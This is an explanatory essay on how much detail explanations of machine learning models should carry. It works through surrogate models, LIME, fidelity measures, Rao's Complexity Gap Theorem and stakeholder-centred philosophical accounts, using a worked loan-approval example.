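# How Detailed an Explanation of a Machine Learning Model Should Be: Stakeholder Understanding and Fidelity

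## What is an explanatory model, and what makes one complex?

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Developers choose its general form and a training procedure, which adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The trained model might label photographs, score loan applications or estimate how likely a patient is to die of pneumonia. Many models have grown too large for anyone to follow, and researchers in explainable AI try to describe in simpler terms why these models produce their outputs.

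An explanation of a machine learning model is very often itself a model, such as a short formula or a few yes-or-no questions, that behaves roughly as the large model does. The large model is called the *target model*, and the small one is called the *explanatory model*, or surrogate. A surrogate has to leave things out, because a full copy would be as hard to follow as the original. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how much it should leave out.

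### Why developers cannot read their own networks

The usual example of an unreadable model is the deep neural network. It is built from simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal if the total clears a threshold. Layers of units feed further layers, and Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, mentions networks with hundreds of billions of connections.

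The developers can look up every one of those weights, but they can't link a weight to anything a person would recognise. Training set the weights through small adjustments in response to the network's mistakes. A programmer who writes "refuse if income is below 20,000" knows what the line is for, but nobody specified a purpose for a weight of 0.37 between two units in the middle of a network. OpenAI, which develops such networks, describes the product of training in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Each unit connects to thousands of others, and most seem to serve several functions at once. The accompanying paper by Leo Gao and colleagues, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), adds that units activate in unpredictable patterns that match no human concept.

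Fleisher doubts that filling in the missing links would remove the opacity. A developer who learned which feature of the world each unit tracks might still find the features too intricate or too oddly defined to understand. This opacity differs from secrecy, where a company withholds its code, because publishing the code would not help the developers understand the model. It also differs from the difficulty a layperson has with any technical object.

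### Readable models and second models

One response is to avoid opaque models and use ones simple enough to serve as their own explanation. *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* (Vaughan and Wallach) describes point systems so simple that a decision-maker can memorise them and apply them without pencil and paper. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) offers two tests of readability. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and the model's parameters in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each part has a plain meaning, as when one node of a decision tree picks out all patients with blood pressure above a certain value.

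Belonging to a simple family of models guarantees neither property. Lipton points out that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, therefore capped the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Making a model more readable can also reduce its performance. OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. The researchers found a tiny circuit (a part of the network that does one particular job) that closes quoted text in Python with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. At a fixed model size, however, forcing more weights to zero made the models less capable. The loss in performance varies by task, and Vaughan and Wallach cite considerable evidence that simple models do nearly as well as complex ones on many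 problems, including some in healthcare and criminal justice.

The other response keeps the opaque model and explains it afterwards, or *post hoc*. Some post hoc explanations involve no second model. For example, a developer can show a doctor similar past cases, or give a rejected applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the input that would have changed the output. But *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) surveyed the field and found that the vast majority of the work produced simplified approximations of the model being explained.

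### How LIME builds an explanation

The best-known method of this type is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited it, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only has to feed inputs to the target model and observe the outputs, without access to the model's internals.

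One of the original examples is a classifier that sorts posts from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". It was right about 94% of the posts that its developers had held back for testing. To explain its verdict on a single post, LIME goes through these steps:

1. It perturbs the input. LIME treats the post as a set of words, each present or absent, and makes thousands of variants by deleting words at random. For a photograph it greys out patches of similar pixels, and for a loan application it changes entries such as salary or total debt.
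2. It runs the target model on every variant and records the output, for instance the probability of "atheism".
3. It weights each variant by its nearness to the original. Knab and colleagues give the standard weight as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls. With their distance measure, D² is just the number of pieces removed. If σ² is 4, a variant that lacks one word gets a weight of 0.78, and a variant that lacks eight gets 0.14.
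4. It fits a sparse linear model to the weighted results. A linear model gives each word a number and adds up the numbers of the words present. "Sparse" means that most of these numbers are zero. LIME first selects a limited set of K words and then finds the numbers that best reproduce the target model's outputs.
5. It reports the words with the largest weights, and the class each one favours.

For that post, the explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy dropped to 57.3%.

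They write the choice of explanation as a single formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The target model is f, the input is x, and ξ(x) is the explanation LIME returns. G is the family of candidate explanatory models, such as all linear models over the words of the post, and g is one candidate. The term πₓ is the nearness weighting from step 3. "Argmin" selects the g that makes the sum in the brackets smallest.

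Lower values are better for both terms in the sum. L measures infidelity. It adds up the squared gaps between the target model's output and the output of g across all the variants, with each squared gap multiplied by the variant's nearness weight. Ω measures complexity, which can be the number of non-zero weights for a linear model or the depth for a decision tree.

Ω keeps LIME from giving a weight to every word in a long post, which would leave the reader with hundreds of numbers. L is also necessary because minimizing Ω alone would produce an empty explanation, which has no complexity but gives the reader no information about the target model.

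The formula doesn't specify how to weigh L, a sum of squared errors, against Ω, a count of words or branches, and the two have no natural common unit. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid choosing a weight by capping Ω. The complexity penalty is zero for an explanation with K words or fewer and infinite for one with more. This makes the calculation manageable, but the amount of detail allowed then depends entirely on the choice of K.

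Increasing K does not fix every problem. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches will reveal this, because the colour belongs to the whole image. A linear explanation also works poorly when a feature's effect depends on the size of the change. Mittelstadt and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller. Someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will probably still think so if told it has three wings, since it may have lost one, but might decide it is a fly if told it has two. A single weight for "wings" cannot represent both responses. Explanations can also be unstable. Knab and colleagues note that two runs on the same input can give different explanations, because the variants are random.

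### How much an explanation covers

LIME's explanations are *local*, meaning that each accounts for one decision and its near variants. A *global* explanation describes the target model's behaviour over all inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues note that good local fidelity implies little about global fidelity, because a feature that matters across most inputs may be irrelevant to the case at hand. To give a view of the whole model, they show the user several local explanations, chosen to cover many important features with little repetition. This adds a second limit, the number of explanations a person has the patience to read.

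Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between the surrogate's simplicity, its accuracy and the size of the domain in which it holds. A short linear formula may closely approximate a loan model for applicants very similar to one the model rejected. The same formula is less accurate when applied to all applicants, and regaining that accuracy requires a longer formula.

*Complexity* is how much an explanation contains, and the right way to count it depends on the use. Lipton observes that the size of a decision tree can grow much faster than the length of a path through it. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on each path can have 1,024 endpoints. An applicant checking one decision reads only ten questions, while an auditor checking the whole tree has to read every branch. The count also depends on the unit. In LIME, ten patches of a photograph count as ten units, even though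 they may hold tens of thousands of pixels.

*Completeness* is how much of the target model's behaviour, or of the causes behind an output, the explanation covers. It tends to rise with complexity, but a complex explanation can still be incomplete. For example, a list of a hundred features with an importance score for each omits how the features combine. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, criticise many explanations for giving vague importance scores like these when readers need to know what the model does with its variables. They also note that an explanation with perfect fidelity and completeness would equal the target model, and if people could understand it, the target model would not have been opaque in the first place.

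### Matching the outputs and matching the process

Researchers use *fidelity*, or *faithfulness*, in two senses. The first is fidelity to outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, report that when an explanation is itself a model, researchers define fidelity as a score for how well it reproduces the target model's decisions. For example, a surrogate that agrees with a loan model on 95 of 100 applications scores 95%. The second sense, for which Jacovi and Goldberg reserve "faithfulness", is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led to the output. They distinguish both from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

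To infer from matching outputs that two models work the same way, we need a further assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg state it explicitly as the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Taken strictly, this is false of computer programs in general, since one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table, and both will always give the same answers.

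A small circuit can perform well on a task without working the way the full network does. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) tested the method that Gao and colleagues use to cut a network down to a small circuit. Each prompt contained two names, and the network had to supply "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori extracted circuits using only prompts in which the names differed in gender, and most of the circuits did well on prompts of that kind. When both names had the same gender, the full network still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. These circuits used a shortcut that the full network could not have been relying on.

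Pressure for simplicity can make this worse. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines a tool for tracing how a language model computes its output. The researchers built a toy model whose workings they knew, and the tool described a chain of several steps as a sum of separate single steps. The tool reproduced the model's outputs but misdescribed how the model computed them. Common complexity penalties, which serve the same purpose as Ω, encouraged the false description. LIME's L would not reflect this kind of error because it compares only outputs, mainly those near x.

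### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the target model, which may itself be wrong about its subject. Vaughan and Wallach retell a case from the 1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model consisted of readable rules, including a rule that asthma *lowered* the risk. Asthma is a serious risk factor, but hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well, and the training data recorded only the good outcomes. "The model lowers the score because the patient has asthma" correctly explains the prediction but is dangerously mistaken as an explanation of who survives pneumonia.

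The difference also makes explanations useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, and 10 of them trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did. An explanation that pointed to the animal's muzzle instead would have been more accurate about wolves and huskies, but it would have hidden the defect.

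A weight that a reader can inspect directly may not describe a cause in the world. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. The weight describes the model, and Afroogh and colleagues insist that the same is true of explanations in this field generally, which concern how a model works rather than how the world works.

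These distinctions don't determine the value of K. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed six words per explanation in one experiment with online workers and ten in the next, and they left other values to future work. They suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle, in which case it would depend on the reader. A developer could instead raise K until L stops falling, in which case it would depend on the target model. This leaves open who or what should determine how much weight Ω gets.

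## Why can fidelity alone not decide how detailed an explanation should be?

If a developer keeps adding detail to an explanation of a complicated model for as long as fidelity rises, the explanation will end up as a copy of the model. The copy has 100% fidelity but is as hard to follow as the original.

An explanation with almost no detail can also have perfect fidelity. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, consider a tautological explanation, which just repeats the model's output for the case at hand. If an applicant asks why the model rejected her, the answer "because the model rejected you" is accurate but useless to her. Günther and colleagues therefore propose, as a minimum test, that an explanation must rule out some of the models that would fit the output alone. The tautology fails this test. A full copy of the target model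 passes because it rules out every other model, but the test doesn't measure whether a person could extract that information from the copy.

A gradient explanation of an image classifier shows how fast the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. Many methods modify the raw gradients, which implicitly replaces the network with a surrogate. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) measures the resulting loss of fidelity as an "explanation gap", the squared difference between the network's gradients and the surrogate's. The raw gradient involves no surrogate, so its gap is zero, but raw gradients of ordinary image classifiers are often too noisy to interpret, as Günther and colleagues note.

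### A lender with a two-out-of-three rule

This invented example is small enough to check every error by hand. A lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three criteria: sufficient income (A), low debt (B) and long employment (C). The lender's model is a large network that has learned exactly this rule. Its developers cannot read the rule from the network, so they test three surrogates on 1,000 applicants. In the table, group 011 has insufficient income, low debt and long employment.

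| Group (ABC) | Applicants | Lender | "Approve if A" | "Approve if A and B" | "Approve if A and (B or C)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 150 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 001 | 100 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 010 | 100 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 011 | 50 | approve | reject (wrong) | reject (wrong) | reject (wrong) |
| 100 | 100 | reject | approve (wrong) | reject | reject |
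| 101 | 80 | approve | approve | reject (wrong) | approve |
| 110 | 220 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 111 | 200 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Agreement with lender | | | 85% | 87% | 95% |

Fidelity rises with each addition to the explanation and reaches 100% with the full rule, "at least two of A, B and C". That rule is easy to read because it involves only three features. A credit model with hundreds of interacting features may have no explanation that is both completely faithful and easy to read.

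### Simplicity, accuracy and the range of inputs

The percentages in the table all refer to the same 1,000 people. A developer can also change which people the explanation covers. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a trade-off between the size of this domain and the explanation's simplicity and accuracy.

Suppose the developers may mention only income and debt. One rule is to approve applicants who have both sufficient income and low debt and reject everyone else. It covers everyone but is wrong about 130 people. Another rule approves applicants who have both and rejects those who have neither. It makes no mistakes, but it covers only 670 applicants and leaves out the 330 who have one without the other. To be right about everyone, the developers need a longer rule that includes employment. The three rules have fidelity scores of 87%, 100% and 100%, so fidelity does not distinguish the full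 rule from the one that leaves out a third of the applicants.

Some systems have this restriction by design. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes hybrid models in which a readable component, such as a list of rules, decides some cases and an opaque model decides the rest. Researchers who build these models call the share of cases that the readable component handles "transparency".

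Almost any explanation becomes accurate if the range of inputs it covers is narrow enough. Shrisha Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, shows this for models whose output cannot change faster than some rate L as the input changes. Within a distance r of the explained case, a surrogate that always returns the model's output for that case is off by at most L × r. If a loan score moves by at most 0.01 per €1,000 of income, this constant is within 0.02 of the model's score for every income up to €2,000 away. As r shrinks towards zero, so does the error, but the explanation becomes a tautology that only restates the model's output for that case.

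Covering the whole range takes a longer explanation. One crude method divides each feature into intervals and stores one number for every combination of intervals. With ten intervals per feature, two features need 100 numbers and ten features need ten billion. Rao uses such a grid to derive an upper limit on the length of an explanation with error δ, which grows roughly as (L/δ)^d for d features. Many models can be explained in far less space, because their outputs follow patterns that the grid does not use. Real data may also fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. If inputs with 1,000 features lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10.

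Developers often fix the range without saying so. To explain an image classifier, they have to compare the image with another image. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that comparing it with a flat grey image makes grey pixels appear to have no effect, while comparing it with a blurred copy makes the classifier appear to use only fine texture and ignore colour.

The range may even include impossible cases. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, generated variants of census records by adding random noise to five numerical features. About 73% of the variants were physically impossible, mostly because a capital gain or loss had become negative. LIME's sampler, applied to a different set of six features, produced impossible records in only 0.2% of cases, so the problem depends heavily on the data and the method. Where it does occur, part of a surrogate's fidelity score can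 come from matching the model on impossible records.

### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao proves that, in one respect, better methods can't avoid the trade-off. He treats the target model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function g that takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of output. He measures a function's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed general-purpose computer. One line of code computes the lender's rule, so its K is small. The shortest program for a table of a million coin-flip decisions is almost certainly about as long as the table, because the decisions have no pattern to exploit.

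The Complexity Gap Theorem states:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

The constant c depends only on the choice of computer. To prove the result, suppose the simpler function g agreed with f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so the shortest program for f could be no longer than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that K(g) is smaller than K(f). Rao also shows that an explanation with no error on any input needs the full K(f) bits. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a commentary on Rao's work, compares such an explanation to a perfectly accurate map, which would have to be as large as the territory.

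The theorem covers only explanations that return an output for every input, because Rao defines an explanation that way. A statement such as "Had your debt been low, the lender would have approved you" does not do that, and neither does a handful of similar past cases, so the theorem does not apply to either.

K(f) also depends on the function, not on the network that computes it. The lender's network may have billions of weights, but the function it has learned can be explained exactly in one line. The theorem still holds here, but it doesn't rule out any explanation that anyone would want. It is hard to say whether a real credit model has learned a similarly short rule, because no general procedure can calculate K.

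A third difficulty is that short programs can be hard to understand. Rao assumes that K corresponds to the mental effort needed to understand a function, but a few lines of code can produce behaviour that nobody would predict from reading them. He lists finding complexity measures closer to human thinking as an open problem.

A shallow decision tree can sometimes be highly accurate. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, 2024) studies trees that approximate a yes-or-no target using simple questions from a given set, and measures a tree's complexity by its depth. For some targets, no such trees get arbitrarily close. For others they do, but no general rate limits how deep they must grow as the required accuracy increases. For all remaining targets, one fixed depth is enough for any required accuracy and any mix of data. The lender's rule is of this last type, because a tree can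 check income and debt, then check employment only if the first two answers differ, so it never needs more than three questions.

When a shorter explanation must differ from the model, the theorem guarantees only that they differ on at least one input. It doesn't establish how many such inputs there are, which ones they are or how much they matter. A surrogate might be wrong once in a billion cases or half the time. *The Explainability Trilemma* gives a harmless example involving a model that reads retinal scans. A simple explanation could match the model on every scan a clinic will ever see and fail only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. But if the clinic's inputs change, because of a new group of patients or a new sensor, they could include scans on which the explanation fails.

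Rao then argues from the theorem that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. This step looks weaker. The proof relies on a lower limit for the *worst-case* error, the largest gap at any single input. That limit equals the smallest possible difference between a right output and a wrong one. The proof needs the limit to increase as the model becomes more complex, but it does not. For a yes-or-no decision, the limit implies only that there is one wrong answer somewhere, which many people would call negligible.

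Rao's idea of a purpose-specific requirement is more useful for choosing a level of detail. It specifies the inputs that matter for a given purpose, the largest tolerable error on those inputs, the acceptable form of explanation and the maximum complexity. Someone has to supply all four before it is possible to determine mathematically whether a suitable explanation exists, and measuring the target model will not provide them.

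### Where the errors fall

The lender's best surrogate, "approve if A and (B or C)", makes all of its mistakes on group 011, the 50 people who have low debt and long employment but insufficient income. It wrongly predicts rejection for all of them, so its fidelity is 95% overall and 0% for this group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) proposes measuring this disparity as the average fidelity minus the fidelity for the subgroup where it is lowest, which here gives 95 percentage points. The gap depends on how the analyst groups the applicants. An analyst who splits them only by income would find 100% fidelity for the 600 with enough income and 87.5% for the 400 without, and would report a gap of 7.5 points.

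A different format makes such errors easier to locate. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) uses two levels of rules. The outer rules define regions, and the inner rules describe the decisions within each region. The method counts how often each rule disagrees with the target model. In this form, the lender's full policy would be: "If income is sufficient, approve if debt is low or employment is long. If income is insufficient, approve if debt is low and employment is long." The 95% surrogate matches this policy for all applicants with sufficient income but omits the only way to be approved without it.

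The average also changes with the mix of applicants. Suppose the lender advertises to long-serving, low-paid workers, and 250 more people like those in group 011 apply. The surrogate now matches the lender's rule for 950 of 1,250 applicants, or 76%, although neither has changed.

The same thing happens with a trained network. Burger trained a small network to separate two crescents of points, chose 50 locations where it gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities, and fitted a surrogate around each. The squared difference between the network's and the surrogate's predicted probabilities averaged 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094, about twice as much, in the inner region closest to the explained point. The overall error is an average of the regional errors, weighted by the share of test samples in each region. Only 4.3% of the samples fell in the inner region, so it contributed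 only about 0.005 of the 0.0536.

At the explained point itself, the surrogate missed the network's probability by about 0.19 on average. Where the network gave 50%, a typical surrogate gave roughly 31% or 69%. Burger picked points on the decision boundary of a two-dimensional toy problem, so the size of the effect may differ for other models. But because the score is a weighted average over a neighbourhood, a surrogate for any model can score well and still fit poorly at the point being explained.

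### Which questions the errors spoil

The 95% surrogate correctly predicts all 450 of the lender's rejections, so its fidelity among rejected applicants is 100%. It is still a bad guide for many of them, because they are likely to ask what would get them approved.

The 100 people in group 001 have long employment but insufficient income and high debt. If they lowered their debt, they would move to group 011 and the lender would approve them. But the surrogate predicts rejection for group 011, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that lowering their debt would not help. For the same reason, the 100 people in group 010 would wrongly conclude that longer employment would not help. The surrogate's error about 50 approved applicants would therefore mislead 200 rejected applicants about one of their two ways to get a loan.

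Choosing the surrogate with the higher score can make the advice worse. "Approve if A" agrees with the lender 85% of the time, and it correctly implies that a higher income would be enough for someone in group 001. "Approve if A and B" agrees 87% of the time, but it wrongly implies that they would need both a higher income and a lower debt, when either would be enough. For group 100, "approve if A" gives the worse advice, since it gets even their present decision wrong.

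The sentence "Had your debt been low, the lender would have approved you" is exact, and it serves an applicant in group 001 better than any of the three surrogates. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes how people can use such statements. Someone who learns that low income led to the refusal can check the lender's income data and contest the decision if they are wrong, or can judge whether to reapply after a pay rise. Reapplying works only if the lender still uses the same model. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that such statements can be computed exactly, which avoids most of the problems of approximation, but that a single alternative may be irrelevant to the recipient. For example, an applicant who cannot reduce her debt would rather hear about income.

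The sentence is much less useful to an auditor. Three yes-or-no features define eight groups, and a rule assigns approval or rejection to each, so 256 rules are possible. The applicant's rejection and the sentence about debt determine the decision for two of the eight groups, which leaves 64 rules. If the auditor also knows that an improvement never turns an approval into a rejection, 8 rules are left, and they still differ in who else gets a loan. An auditor who wants to know how the lender treats people with low incomes needs the full rule.

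The auditor's position is worse when features vary continuously, as income in euros does. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual then reveals nothing about the model's output at other inputs, unless the reader knows that the model is simple in a specific way, such as being a tree of limited depth. The same is true of any finite number of such counterfactuals. The exception is a counterfactual guaranteed to be the *nearest* input with a different outcome, because every closer input must then share the original outcome. The search methods used in practice do not give that guarantee.

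Someone may also want to know which feature mattered most, but equally faithful surrogates can rank different features first. Burger explained the same 250 census cases several times with LIME's fitting procedure, changing only how the nearby samples were drawn. Five of the versions had average squared errors between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Yet shuffling the features among the samples changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of cases, and just drawing a fresh sample changed it in 8%.

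An explanation with a higher fidelity score can be less correct. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, used LIME to explain a decision tree that identifies which of 12 copyists wrote a passage of a twelfth-century Bible. They knew the right answer because they could read the tree's rules. With the original features, LIME ranked the features in those rules at the top and correctly showed which counted for the verdict and which against, but its fit score, R², was 0.13, where 1 is perfect. They then overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value. LIME was now wrong about whether some features counted for or against the verdict, yet R² rose to 0.39. This is one example with one small tree, but it shows that a developer who picked the explanation with the higher score could pick the wrong one.

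A developer might instead ask what the complex model has learned that a simple one would miss. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examined simple surrogates of networks that predict numerical values. Some of the surrogates matched their network closely but did not reproduce the gain in accuracy over simpler models that justified using the network. In several cases they predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

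Developers can publish more than an average. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that they state which neighbourhood a surrogate applies to and what share of test cases it fits acceptably, and that they flag regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. The lender would then publish a warning about group 011 alongside the 95%. Groups 001 and 010 would still have a perfect score, because the surrogate correctly predicts all 200 of their decisions. To find the bad advice, the developers would first have to consider what those applicants want to know.

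## Should the audience's need to understand set the level of detail?

A rejected loan applicant and an auditor need different information about the same lender. Many researchers conclude that the reader's needs should determine how much an explanation contains. This view is common in human-centred explainable AI, which studies explanations from the user's side. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) describes that movement as a response to the assumption that technical fidelity is enough. Researchers in the movement want explanations to start from users' goals, decisions and mental models (how users think a system behaves). Philosophers of science began a similar argument about explanation in general decades earlier.

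### Explanations as answers to questions

The philosopher Carl Hempel treated an explanation as an argument that derives an event from laws and particular facts. He wanted the concept of explanation, like that of mathematical proof, not to depend on who is asking. Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of explanation*, instead defined an explanation as "an answer to a why-question". In his account, a why-question has a topic (the fact that needs explaining), a contrast class (the alternatives the asker has in mind), and a relevance relation (which determines what kind of factor counts as an answer).

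Suppose the lender with the two-out-of-three rule rejects a woman who has a long work history but a low income and high debt. If she asks why it rejected her instead of approving her, the answer is that she met one criterion and needed two. If she asks why it rejected her but approved her neighbour, who also has a low income and a long work history, the answer is the neighbour's low debt. An engineer asking about the same rejection may want to know how the network computed it, which changes the relevance relation. The engineer's answer contains different information from the applicant's, so choosing between them involves more than deciding how much to cut.

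Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen has no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation. If the asker's context makes the position of the planets relevant, a horoscope can count as an explanation. Some philosophers who care about the audience also find this too permissive. Páez (2019), for example, says in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that van Fraassen's theory lacks any objectivity.

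Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, avoids the problem by requiring an explanation both to depict what in the world is responsible for the event and to be able to create understanding in its audience. She argues that most philosophical accounts ignore the second requirement or treat it as secondary. Fleisher, who builds on her later work, describes explanations as acts of communication that convey information about causal patterns. A causal pattern is a regularity in what happens when someone changes one factor and leaves the others alone. It can have exceptions, and describing one takes much less detail than giving a full causal history.

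An explanation has to report causal patterns that exist in the network, and the audience's needs determine which ones. One pattern in the lender's network is that lowering the debt turns a rejection into an approval for people with a low income and long employment. Another is the effect of one unit's signal on the next unit. The horoscope is not an explanation, because the planets do not affect the network's decision.

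*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that the earlier proposals remained informal and offers a formal account. It treats explaining as part of a conversation about what would have happened if things had been different. According to the paper, several qualities that philosophers usually list as virtues of good explanations follow from this account without being added as extra rules. The paper also avoids the broader claim, often associated with van Fraassen, that nothing distinguishes explanation from other communication.

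### The pragmatic turn

Páez argues that researchers in explainable AI should aim for understanding rather than explanations in the traditional sense. One of his reasons is that a traditional explanation must be true, and he thinks nobody can meet this condition for the decisions of an opaque network.

Another reason is that physics students are supposed to become experts and eventually master the best explanations in the field, whereas a doctor or parole officer who uses a machine learning model isn't supposed to become a computer scientist. An explanation that suits a computer scientist may therefore never suit them. Páez complains that researchers often build explanations for themselves instead of for these users.

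Páez compares a good surrogate to a subway map, which changes the distances between stations and the exact positions of the tunnels so that passengers can follow the network more easily. The map must still show the correct number of lines, stations and intersections. It is accurate enough for a passenger choosing where to change trains, but not for an engineer planning to dig near a tunnel. Whether a representation is "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, therefore depends on its use.

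Páez, however, first requires a surrogate to be as faithful to the target model as possible and completely open about its limitations. He then balances fidelity against how well the intended users can understand the surrogate, given their background knowledge, expertise and available time. He also warns that methods designed only to show how inputs relate to outputs are more likely to follow users' preferences and expectations, which makes them prone to oversimplification and bias.

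### Audience and purpose

The most explicit definition in this tradition comes from Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*. They hold that a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience information enabling it to draw the inferences it needs for the purposes at issue. The definition leads to a series of questions for anyone planning an explanation:

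1. Who is the audience, and what purpose does the explanation serve?
2. What does the audience need to be able to infer?
3. What information would make those inferences possible?
4. Who will supply it?

If the purpose is to help the rejected woman get a loan, she needs to infer which changes would lead to approval. So the lender has to tell her that either a higher income or a lower debt would be enough.

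Answering the questions can show that the audience wants something other than a fuller account of the model's reasoning. Nyrup and Robinson cite a hospital project that built a tool for detecting sepsis. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was designed to support. They were not interested in what had caused the sepsis, since the treatment would be the same whatever the cause.

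A short, exact explanation can also fail. In another of their examples, a system predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using the simple rule that activity in a certain set of pixels makes a jam more likely. If those pixels show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, a traffic planner can work out why the rule succeeds and whether roadworks would disrupt it. If they are scattered across several cameras, the planner learns almost nothing, although the rule is equally simple and faithful. If they show a car park in another part of the city, the planner knows what the pixels depict but still needs to know how parking there could affect the junction. Cutting detail would not help in either of the last two cases.

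Nyrup and Robinson apply the same test to a model that a research team built to predict whether patients with disorders of consciousness would recover within 12 months. The model was 88% accurate on patients outside the original data. The team called it interpretable, partly because it is a linear formula with only nine inputs. Nyrup and Robinson argue that this claim means little without a specified audience and purpose. They rate the model as highly explainable for neuroscientists doing further research, because its inputs include known brain areas and the connections between them, which the scientists can compare with earlier findings. They say it needs separate assessments for a hospital deciding whether to deploy it and for a doctor reasoning about a patient.

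The purposes in their definition come from the conversation about whether the system is explainable, and may differ from the audience's own. For example, Mo may say he understands his fridge because he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he may say he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there, because she can repair it. Whether Jill understands the fridge in that sense depends on her ability to repair it, even if she has no interest in doing so. Similarly, a legislator can argue that loan applicants *should* be able to contest decisions, whether or not they have asked to.

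Fleisher defines the field's basic terms relative to a stakeholder, meaning anyone who builds, uses, checks or is affected by a model. A model is *interpretable*, or "transparent", for a stakeholder if that person can understand it to a sufficient degree. A decision tree can be interpretable for its developer but not for an applicant. A model is *explainable* to a stakeholder if it comes with a method whose output puts that person in a position to understand why the model made its decision. The definitions do not specify what degree of understanding is sufficient.

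### The explanations people accept from each other

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, proposes a standard for people who want to know whether an automated decision was justified. When a machine takes over a human role, such as assessing prisoners for parole, he thinks it should normally meet the same standards of explanation as the person it replaces. People usually explain their decisions by citing a few beliefs and aims. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most of the members, such as damage to the local parks, rather than the details of the councillors' brain activity.

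Zerilli argues that an explanation of this type is often enough for a machine too, provided it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do. It need not describe how the network calculates. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he suggests treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals whenever this makes its behaviour easier to predict, though he does not claim that it literally believes anything. A parole tool's "beliefs" would include generalisations such as "offenders over 21 with an offence above 8 on a 10-point scale of seriousness are high-risk".

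Predicting a model's results can require little detail. Zerilli cites research on a risk-assessment tool used by law enforcement agencies in the United States. The tool had 137 variables, but the researchers could predict its results from as few as two, the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

Zerilli says an explanation should be at least as accurate as the reasons human decision-makers give. He admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithful those reasons are, but he sees no basis for expecting a machine's explanations to be less faithful. He thinks the prediction tools he discusses are too simple to have hidden motives and are unlikely to be more complex than a brain.

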